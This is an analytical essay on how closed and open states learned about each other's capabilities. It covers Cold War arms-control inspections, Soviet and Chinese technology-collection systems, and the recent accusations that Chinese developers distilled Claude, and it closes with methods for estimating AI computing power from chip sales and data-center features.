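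In *The Glasnost tours*, Hoffman (2010) draws on internal Kremlin papers to describe how this happened. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist whom Gorbachev listened to, pushed for the project against strong opposition from the military. To satisfy the generals, he and the Americans agreed to switch off the instruments if Soviet testing resumed. The stations could therefore help show that no tests were taking place at the site, but they could not measure a Soviet weapon. Moscow resumed testing in February 1987. In September the two teams set off three large chemical explosions instead, to measure the stations' sensitivity.

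The party leadership approved the project in the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, the day the Americans began to set up the first station. The resolution also ordered the propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from a station, so Soviet citizens heard about it through coverage the party had ordered.

Seven months later, on 12 February 1987, the Central Committee rejected Velikhov's proposal to invite Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret test range. The Pentagon had claimed that the Soviet Union had two lasers there that could attack satellites, and Velikhov wanted to show that this was untrue. The committee's staff objected that visitors would quickly realize how old the equipment was. Velikhov took a group there in July 1989. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, found lasers that anyone could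 have bought from an industrial supplier in the West, and a computer wired together from transistor boards. As in Khrushchev's time, the Soviets had used secrecy to hide weakness, and this had helped the Pentagon argue for more weapons.

That same week Velikhov's guests carried radiation detectors aboard the cruiser *Slava* on the Black Sea to test whether they could tell from outside if a missile had a nuclear warhead. The Soviet hosts had rehearsed the visit for weeks because they feared revealing the warhead's design.

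Americans caused some of the delay in restricting tests. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. The United States and the Soviet Union spent from 1982 to 1990 renegotiating how to verify two test treaties that they had both been observing since 1977.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

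The ABM Treaty let each side build large early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward. The rule was meant to stop either side from using them to direct a nationwide defense. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border and facing across 2,500 miles of its own territory.

Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. American officials warned that it suited a nationwide missile defense. Both governments had more accurate accounts in their files. A June 1986 CIA report, which Hoffman describes, said the radar closed a gap in the early-warning network and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and keep it near transport. The agency did not release any of the report until 2000. In December 1986, Katayev, an official in the Central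 Committee's defense department, wrote in an internal note that the radar did contradict the treaty (Katayev 1986).

The Soviet government took nearly three years to admit publicly that its radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. In September 1987 Velikhov took members of Congress and journalists to the site, where they shot more than 1,000 photographs without interference. Gorbachev then offered to pause construction for a year, but George Shultz, the secretary of state, insisted on demolition. That November five senior Soviet officials recommended holding out for American concessions in return for demolishing the radar. Their paper, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), pointed to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. In 1988 a Soviet negotiator suggested that the two countries run the Krasnoyarsk radar together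 to track objects in deep space. He also mentioned a Kremlin faction that strongly opposed destroying it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the new legislature that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported his explanation that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the five officials' paper two years earlier.

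The Krasnoyarsk case is the best evidence that domestic opening mattered, since Shevardnadze was answering to a legislature that had not existed in that form a year before. But American intelligence had discovered the radar, not Soviet reporters or legislators. Shevardnadze also told the legislators that demolishing it would clear the way for the strategic arms treaty. The Soviet government probably demolished the radar because Washington would accept nothing less, and glasnost explains why Shevardnadze spoke so frankly about it.

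### Inspecting missiles that no longer exist

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles, including the mobile, three-warhead SS-20, and the United States 846.

Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the INF Treaty hugely unequal but say Soviet leaders believed it served the national interest. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Gorbachev made the larger concessions. In February 1987 he stopped insisting on a single deal that also covered strategic weapons and missile defense, and later he gave up the newly deployed SS-23, hoping for a 1988 treaty that would halve strategic weapons.

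American and allied pressure alone does not explain why Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors live beside a missile factory. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), the official American account, names American persistence and allied solidarity as the main reasons the negotiations succeeded. That pressure was real, and it probably led Moscow to agree in November 1984, before Gorbachev took over, to return to the talks. But Yuri Andropov had faced the first of the same American missiles in Europe in 1983 and had responded by walking out.

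The two sides first exchanged numbers, locations, dimensions, photographs and site diagrams for each missile type. Soviet negotiators put off setting up a working group on this for months, then handed over their data in four installments between 26 October and 2 December 1987, six days before the signing. The closed state's declaration gave the United States information that thirty years of spying had not, and the figures embarrassed American intelligence. It had estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 30 launchers for one class of shorter-range missile, but the declaration listed 82, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*. Satellites had been good at counting silos, but these launchers were mobile.

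The inspectors then checked the declarations. According to an official history available from the Federation of American Scientists, in the first 60 days, from July 1988, American teams made 114 inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31 at American sites. Together they recorded 7,681 items covered by the treaty. The treaty applied the same rules to both sides, but the Soviet Union had more missiles in more places and so had to open far more sites to inspection.

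After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, and fewer for another ten. A team flew to an agreed point of entry and had 24 hours to name a site. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last a day. Soviet negotiators had at first resisted such short notice, and had assumed that inspectors would count whatever their hosts showed them. The Americans wanted inspectors to look inside any structure or container at the site large enough to hide a missile. The Soviets eventually accepted both the short notice and the searches.

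The Soviets proposed the strictest measure. The United States had dropped its proposal to station inspectors at missile factories because the treaty would end production. In October 1987 the Soviets pointed out that the first stage of the SS-20 looked very much like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile they were still allowed to build. They offered to let Americans watch the gate of the plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled both missiles. Thirty American inspectors were stationed there and could scan every missile canister that came out and open eight a year. Soviet inspectors likewise watched the gate of a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. The Soviets also agreed that, up to six times a year at American request, they would open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases and roll the missiles out so satellites could see them.

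Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist who went on 34 inspections, told the official historians how far her Soviet hosts went to show that they were complying. That was good evidence about the declared sites, but not about undeclared ones. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, acknowledged this limit in December 1987, saying in remarks filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that the treaty could not guarantee that no missile was hidden on Soviet territory. Only inspections "anytime, anywhere" that could not be refused would come close to that, and by then it was the United States that had decided against them.

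### Americans discover that inspection is mutual

In March 1987 American negotiators asked for the right to inspect any suspect facility on demand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. An official conceded that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, and said the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's.

By August, after Gorbachev had endorsed strict verification, Washington was retreating from it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had demanded a ban on surprise inspections wherever Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. It added that Britain and West Germany had similar worries about their own bases. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary,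 said the Soviets must not use verification to acquire American technology.

The State Department denied any softening. Its spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that Moscow's agreement in July to give up every missile of this kind had made cheating easier to detect. This argument has some merit. If each side may keep 100 warheads, an inspector who finds a missile has to work out whether it is legal, but under a complete ban any missile is a violation. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, prepared for the Senate the following March, officials had also weighed the value of inspecting suspect sites against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States, and had decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better.

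An internal CIA note from 1985 asked why anyone would want a deal with a country so secretive that the deal would need on-site inspection to work. As long as Moscow refused inspections, Washington could demand them without having to accept any itself.

The best-documented objections came from government agencies and allies. Pentagon officials relayed most of what is known of the contractors' concerns. One official told the Los Angeles Times that he expected Soviet inspectors to have access to every building at a General Dynamics factory in San Diego, though only a few made launchers for the banned cruise missiles. Such worries had a precedent, since a Soviet defector had said that officials touring American aircraft plants wore sticky-soled shoes to pick up metal filings that would reveal which alloys the factories used. The Soviets also took precautions before foreigners visited a chemical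 weapons depot at Shikhany. Workers painted the walls, repaved the roads and brushed over the ground, which an American official said was meant to stop anyone from taking samples.

Experts disagreed about which side would learn more. William Harris of the RAND Corporation thought the Soviets would gather more information but that the Americans would find theirs just as useful, because they had known so little. Others thought American production technology was worth more than anything to be found at a Soviet base. A Pentagon official expected Soviet inspectors to look for signs of secret programs such as stealth aircraft rather than for treaty violations, which a reporter from Tass, the Soviet news agency, could learn about by attending congressional hearings. If he was right, American openness allowed Soviet inspectors to spend their entire visits on the few things the United States did hide.

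Both governments were willing to open secret sites that they chose themselves. In December 1989 the United States showed eight leading Soviet scientists two laboratories working on missile defense and asked for nothing in return. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation and went on the trip, writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that he suspected the Americans of trying to draw his country into a ruinously expensive race. He adds that Moscow would have refused if Washington had asked to visit Soviet laboratories in exchange.

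### START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, applied these methods to the weapons each side was keeping. It limited each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, under agreed counting rules, and halved the Soviet force of 308 heavy missiles. Inspection was harder than under the INF Treaty because inspectors had to check that neither side had more weapons than the treaty allowed. The verification measures Nazarkin lists include data exchanges, notifications, many kinds of on-site inspection and permanent monitoring of plants that assembled mobile missiles. Each side also got full access to the telemetry from the other's missile tests, which ended the dispute over encryption that remained from SALT II.

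The Soviet military still kept things from its diplomats. Nazarkin had instructions to secure the right to build replacement silos for heavy missiles, but nobody explained why. When the Americans asked, he guessed that the generals were worried about losing the silos in Kazakhstan, and informally gave the Americans that explanation. Days later the Soviet defense minister told his American counterpart that there were no plans for new silos, and two Soviet ministers had to send a formal letter to clear up the confusion.

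American openness caused trouble in Moscow as well. *The New York Times* published ideas that Nazarkin had discussed privately with Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator, and Nazarkin's superiors reprimanded him for departing from instructions. In April 1990 *The Washington Post* ran an article that emphasized Soviet concessions. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for defense, cited it as proof that even Americans thought the treaty benefited only their side, and tried to stop the talks. Gorbachev overruled Baklanov, who later joined the attempted coup of August 1991.

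The August 1991 coup came three weeks after START was signed, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its inspection rights, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *START and INF treaty inspections* (2012), although Russians made most of the START visits to American sites.

### How long the opening lasted

Intrusive inspections continued after glasnost. INF inspections ended on schedule in June 2001, after 13 years. Americans carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams, according to an undated count from the Federation of American Scientists that may not cover the full period. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START until that treaty expired in December 2009. The Kremlin had controlled Russia's main television channels for years when Russia signed START's successor, New START, in 2010. Russia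 still accepted 18 inspections a year and twice-yearly data exchanges, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*.

Foreign inspectors therefore worked in the Soviet Union before its press was free, and they were still working in Russia long after the press had lost much of its freedom. This suggests that both openings came from decisions at the top, and that inspections did not depend on a free press. Gorbachev's opponents in the military could not use the press or the courts to block him, and he could override them as long as he stayed in power. For the same reason, a later leader could undo his decision without much argument. Leaders of open societies can also withdraw from arms control agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, the second time citing Russian violations.

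New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States sought to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from traveling, according to *Russia and US Enter a World With No Nuclear Limits*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. Russia lost less information than the United States did, since Congress still debated the American arsenal in public.

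New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump said he preferred a new and better treaty to an extension. Last-minute reports described a temporary deal, but RUSI's *New START Expiry* could not establish whether it would include inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month. In Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026), the nuclear policy expert Pavel Podvig said the treaty's inspections, data exchange and notifications had been more valuable than its caps. Under New START, an American inspector could choose a Russian missile and count its warheads. Satellites can still count the silos, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

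## How closed states collect foreign science and technology

Arms treaties made each side disclose how many missiles it had and where they were. Open societies also publish technical information about how to build things, which no treaty required. Soviet scientists used one such publication, the Smyth Report, in the 1940s. By the 1970s the Soviet government had a large organization that collected foreign technical information and passed it to the factories that could use it.

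Closed states collected foreign science and technology by lawful means, such as subscribing to journals, attending conferences and buying machines, and also by espionage and smuggling. The same officials ran both kinds of collection, sometimes to get the same item.

### The Soviet request system

In 1981 Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated stolen technology, began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000. According to *The Farewell Dossier*, by Gus Weiss, a White House aide who worked with the material, the documents named more than 200 KGB technology officers stationed in the West and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited.

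American officials published many more figures in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report doesn't name its authors or Vetrov, though some of its data probably came from him. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy and wrote that the recipient might "find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

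A Soviet weapons designer who wanted a Western part or document asked his ministry for it. The Military-Industrial Commission, whose members were the top executives of the defense ministries, turned the requests from 12 industries into a single list with priorities and budgets. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year for these purchases, a sum the Americans valued at $1.4 billion. The list sometimes named the company or even the person who had the item. The commission allotted more than 50,000 rubles for documents on the space shuttle's control system and more than 1.25 million for an American Mark 46 torpedo.

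The commission then assigned each request to one or more collectors: the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence), the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences, and the state committees for science and technology and for foreign economic relations. East European intelligence services also helped. The science committee also controlled foreign currency for legal purchases and asked the intelligence services to secretly obtain items it could not get openly, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982).

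The same committee processed the incoming material and monitored how well the factories used it. Each ministry evaluated its share, and the commission reported the results every year to government and party leaders. Ordinary scientific literature had its own channel. VINITI, an institute founded in Moscow in 1952, read foreign journals and published short summaries in Russian, so that an engineer who knew no English could still find out what a paper contained.

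From 1976 to 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests for foreign technology. They brought back over 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents. Soviet industry used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents. The United States said this material helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year in the early 1980s.

The figure of 5,000 projects is less striking when broken down by type of benefit. According to Defense Secretary Weinberger, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), foreign material had raised the technical level of 66 percent of the projects, shortened or eliminated stages of research in 27 percent, started 5 percent and changed the direction of 2 percent. Raising the technical level could mean a large improvement or a very small one. Weinberger said the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union," but he was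 also arguing for tighter export controls.

The sources also disagree about how often the collectors succeeded. The Pentagon report says they met about a third of the requests each year, in whole or in part, while Weiss says the KGB's technology branch met two-thirds to three-quarters of its own requests. Both could be right if unmet requests stayed on the list. A request with a one-in-three chance of being met each year would have about a 70 percent chance of being met within three years (1 − (2/3)³).

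### How much of it was secret

About 90 percent of the 100,000 documents that the Soviet Union collected each year were unclassified. Company, export or other government rules restricted 10 to 20 percent of the unclassified documents, so about 72 to 81 percent of the total were unrestricted.

From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, documents from NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source for Soviet aerospace engineers. They covered the space shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and engines. Soviet planners also picked out at least 35 scientific conferences in advance as likely to help with particular military problems. Papers from an international radar conference helped the Soviets design circuits for satellite radars.

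The Soviets estimated that what they learned at the most useful conferences saved about 100 man-years of research. Documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter probably saved more than 1,000 man-years of research and five years of development. According to a Pentagon report, the KGB and the GRU obtained these documents.

Soviet evaluators rated only 5 to 10 percent of fulfilled collection requests as most significant for military research, and intelligence services fulfilled about 90 percent of those. The material they obtained was not necessarily stolen, because KGB and GRU officers also collected conference papers. Alexander Orlov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, wrote in *The Theory and Practice of Soviet Intelligence* that his colleagues regarded only secretly obtained information as true intelligence, so they may have undervalued openly available material.

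Western governments probably used classification, embargoes or other rules to control about 76 percent of the documents and hardware that Soviet evaluators considered most significant. Theft mattered more for this material than for the rest, but Soviet collectors could get roughly a quarter of it without breaking any government's rules.

Before 1980, Soviet buyers legally imported hundreds of tons of the pure silicon used to make chips. When Western governments restricted the sales, the buyers kept getting it through intermediaries in other countries. In the same way, they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, some controlled and some not. Richard Mueller, a West German trader who at one time had more than 75 companies, tried in 1983 to send Soviet buyers seven large American computers by way of South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German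 authorities seized much of the shipment.

Other methods were legal but deceptive. During the détente of the 1970s, senior Soviet computer and electronics managers obtained visas to visit a watch company in Mineola, New York. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor company to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object. Weiss says the KGB had studied American regulations and knew they allowed the late change.

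### China's collectors and their manual

In 1991 two Chinese specialists, Huo and Wang, published *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence*, a textbook that Western newspapers later called a spy manual. According to the Taipei Times (1999), the textbook claimed that the Chinese military could get about 80 percent of the intelligence it needed from open sources and had to get the rest from secret ones.

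The newspaper made the 80 percent figure sound stronger than it is. Huo and Wang were repeating a foreign estimate, not measuring Chinese results. In a translation circulated by Information Security News, a mailing list, they write that "in foreign countries it is believed" that public materials can supply 80 percent or more. The Chinese word in the title, *qingbao*, means both "intelligence" and "information," so some of the work the book describes is closer to what English speakers would call library work than to spying.

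According to the book, a collector finds out what users need, then sets a policy, draws up a plan, gathers the material and asks the users whether it helped. The collector might take everything from one source, such as all of NASA's reports on film, or look for anything bearing on a user's problem. The chapter *Methods and Techniques of Obtaining Information* calls buying, ordering and searching databases the most important and most common procedures. It also covers classified information, which it says collectors generally obtain through a single channel.

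The chapter *National Defense S&T Intelligence Sources Discussed* ranks documents as the most important source because they are cheap, plentiful and easy to store, but a result may take two or three years to appear in one. Conversations with scientists provide information sooner and often include details that never reach the published paper. Physical samples can be measured and tested, and they cost less than importing the technology, although visitors to an exhibition cannot take the objects apart.

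By 1991 China had about 4,000 organizations doing this work, but they coordinated poorly. *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work*, another chapter of the book, complains that each organization tried to build its own library and that rising prices were forcing all of them to buy less. Collectors gathered large amounts of material that few people used, while people working on economic problems could not find what they needed. *Sources and Techniques* cites surveys showing that only about 10 percent of the material ever circulated. This figure cannot be compared directly with the fifth of documents that Soviet industry used, because a document can circulate without helping anyone.

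The book's references include the 1985 American report on Soviet collection, which the Pentagon had sent to its technical information center for unlimited distribution. The report warned that Soviet collectors were searching public databases like the center's, and Chinese collectors later found the report in such a database.

*China's STI Operations* (2021), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the later Chinese system. They argue that Chinese officials turn to open sources first, whereas American agencies mostly use them to support secret reporting. Chinese leaders also take a personal interest in foreign science, which has a lower priority in American intelligence. They propose a US national center to analyze foreign science and technology. If they are right, part of the imbalance comes from how much effort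 each country puts into reading the other's publications, and the United States could reduce that part even if China became no more open.

### What East Germany gained

Most claims about the value of stolen technology come from the agencies that stole it or the agencies trying to stop them. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures that value independently, using a surviving database from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. In it, the ministry's foreign branch recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from its sources in the West between 1968 and 1989.

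East Germany's request system resembled the Soviet one. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. His application received a number, and in 1988 several sources delivered material that partly met the request.

The two economists used the keywords in each record to assign the information to 16 industries. They then tested whether industries that received more information went on to close more of their productivity gap with West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital, and used patent applications to control for each country's own research.

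An industry that was already improving might have asked for more stolen material, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. To reduce this problem, the 2017 draft also reports one estimate using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and another using the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate.

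By the published estimate, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower in 1989 without the espionage. If the East had been 40 percent as productive as the West, it would have been about 35 percent as productive without spying. A small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain, which fits what Soviet evaluators said about their own collection.

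The size of the effect is uncertain. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) called it "quantitatively modest" in the earlier draft, estimating that the gap, then 189 percent, would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. East Germany also had unusual advantages in espionage, since its agents spoke the same language as their targets and lived next door. The Soviet Union and China may have gained less from each item.

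### Why the Soviet Union still fell behind

Soviet engineers could copy what they obtained. Their version of an early Intel microprocessor even included Intel's part number in its own. But the Pentagon report predicted that copying would get harder. Engineers copying a new chip had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and then master each step of making it. By the time they finished, the manufacturer would probably be selling a better chip.

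The Americans said Soviet weaknesses lay in design, testing and systems integration, not in basic science. They blamed poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, isolation from the West and too much secrecy. Stealing a blueprint does not give a factory good quality control, and Weiss says Soviet managers struggled to turn even their own laboratory results into products.

Stealing technology can also displace a country's own research. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

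Estimates vary widely on how far behind the Soviets remained. The Pentagon report put the gap in microelectronics at four to six years in 1985, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The gap may have widened after 1985, as the report had predicted, or American officials may have overstated how quickly it was closing.

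Vetrov's documents also let Western governments disrupt the system. They expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss says he also persuaded William Casey, the CIA director, to feed Soviet collectors altered products that would work at first and fail later. By his account, these included computer chips, turbines for a gas pipeline and plans for chemical plants. He thought it would succeed even if the KGB discovered the scheme, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything they had stolen. Weiss is describing the success of his own idea, so his account needs more support than it has. Still, a collector who relies on a rival's technical information has to worry that some of it is false.

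### The American decision to keep basic research open

In August 1982, the Defense Department blocked the presentation of about 100 papers at an engineering conference in San Diego because it feared Soviet visitors would learn from them. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson published *Scientific Communication and National Security*.

The Corson panel agreed that the Soviet Union was gaining a lot of American technology but found that very little of it came through universities and open scientific exchange. It argued that the United States would be safer staying ahead through better research than hiding what it knew, a policy the panel called "security by accomplishment." Restrictions would slow American scientists, who also learned from one another's papers, and the Soviet Union could still acquire technology through spies and smugglers.

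The panel allowed for limited restrictions on some unclassified research. The work had to be in a fast-moving field where science quickly became technology, have a direct military use, and offer the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit. The United States also had to be the only source of the information, or share it only with countries that guarded it equally well.

President Reagan adopted a similar policy in National Security Decision Directive 189, signed in September 1985, the same month as the Pentagon report. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any research it needed to control. It defined fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research or industrial design and production.

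The Pentagon report mostly supports this distinction. Soviet collectors who targeted universities for military purposes mainly wanted applied engineering, and the academic and other overt collectors supplied only about 5 percent of the most significant acquisitions. But the NASA documents and conference papers show that unclassified engineering could help a rival a great deal. The report suggested screening public databases more carefully, but said this might also slow American research.

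### Learning from another company's model

An AI company can sell access to a model while keeping its design secret, an arrangement that does not fit easily into the categories of 1985. Customers never receive the model itself, but they can ask it questions and keep the answers. With enough answers, they can train a smaller or weaker model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Companies commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers forbid customers to build competing models this way.

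In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

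Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. It also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is fairly strong evidence that somebody was systematically collecting answers, but weaker evidence about how much the answers improved any Chinese model, which would depend on how developers used them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the accusation and used it to argue for strict controls on chip exports.

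The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American accusations groundless. DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published the paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's systems. This denial covers only R1 and predates the 2026 accusations, so it does not answer them.

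Anthropic was selling its models' answers, but not to these customers or for this purpose, so using false accounts to get around its rules was neither lawful open-source collection nor the theft of a secret blueprint. Outsiders cannot judge how much the Chinese companies gained, because that would require comparing Anthropic's logs with the companies' training data, and both are trade secrets.

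## What can be seen of American and Chinese AI computing power and investment

Computing power is harder to hide than training data because it needs large physical facilities. AI developers train and run their models on tens of thousands of specialized chips at a time, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city and need rows of large fans for cooling. Other companies make the chips, sell them and ship them across borders. Researchers estimate how much computing power a country has from the records and physical traces of this activity.

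Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, began selling in 2022, and a chip that does 2.5 times as many calculations per second counts as 2.5 H100s. The unit measures peak speed and ignores memory, so it undervalues some chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but on some tasks it runs a trained model about as well as an H100 because it has plenty of fast memory.

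### From chip sales to a country's share

Estimates of computing power start with chip sales. Analysts work out roughly how many chips Nvidia sold by dividing the revenue it reports each quarter by likely prices. They can also use suppliers' reports to estimate the number of chips that never go on the open market. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and publishes little about how many it has, but Broadcom, which supplies them, is a listed company. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

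Researchers then work out who bought the chips, mainly from capital spending and suppliers' accounts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used an estimate that Microsoft had provided 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2023, and assumed that it also received 19 percent of the H100s. Estimates of Nvidia's total H100 production ran from 2.5 million to 4.5 million, which put Microsoft's share between 475,000 and 855,000. The estimate varied by almost a factor of two even though Microsoft is one of the largest listed companies in an open society.

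Customs records help show which country the chips went to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines them with domestic production figures and estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. These shares show where the chips are, but not who uses them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and most of them rent some of it to customers in other countries.

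All such totals go out of date quickly, because the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year.

### One building in Abilene, Texas

Sales figures do not show how much compute is at a particular site, so researchers look at the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff found some of Amazon's data centers. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. An AI data center looks much like a warehouse from above, but it has cooling fans on the roof or alongside, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

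American permits provide details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company normally needs an air quality permit before installing them. Google and Amazon have no exemption like the one President Clinton gave the secret air base in Nevada. Many local governments post the permit applications online, and these list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

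Cooling equipment can also be used to estimate a data center's power capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. In an image of Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using a model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion rules.

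The group had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. Some were direct reports, and the group calculated others from the cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the group judged 147 the most trustworthy. It converts that figure into computing power with its general formulas, based on the site's Nvidia chip, which is rated at 1,200 watts and is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

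| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total power of one building | Comparison of six sources | 147 MW |
| Power that reaches the computers | 147 ÷ 1.4, to allow for cooling and losses | 105 MW |
| Power per chip, with its share of servers and networking | 1,200 watts × 1.74 | 2,088 watts |
| Number of chips | 105 MW ÷ 2,088 watts | About 50,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 50,000 × 2.5 | About 126,000 |

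Crusoe, the company that built the site, has said that each building can hold up to 50,000 of these chips. This figure agrees with the result, but it is a weak check because Epoch AI also used Crusoe's disclosures.

An Abilene building would hold about 119,000 H100-equivalents if its true power were at the low end of the six sources' figures, and about 163,000 if it were at the high end. The uncertainty is larger for a typical site, which has fewer sources. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For this building, that margin would give a range of 90,000 to 176,000 H100-equivalents.

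Even the factor of 1.4 depends on identifying the equipment correctly. The group at first mistook another type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

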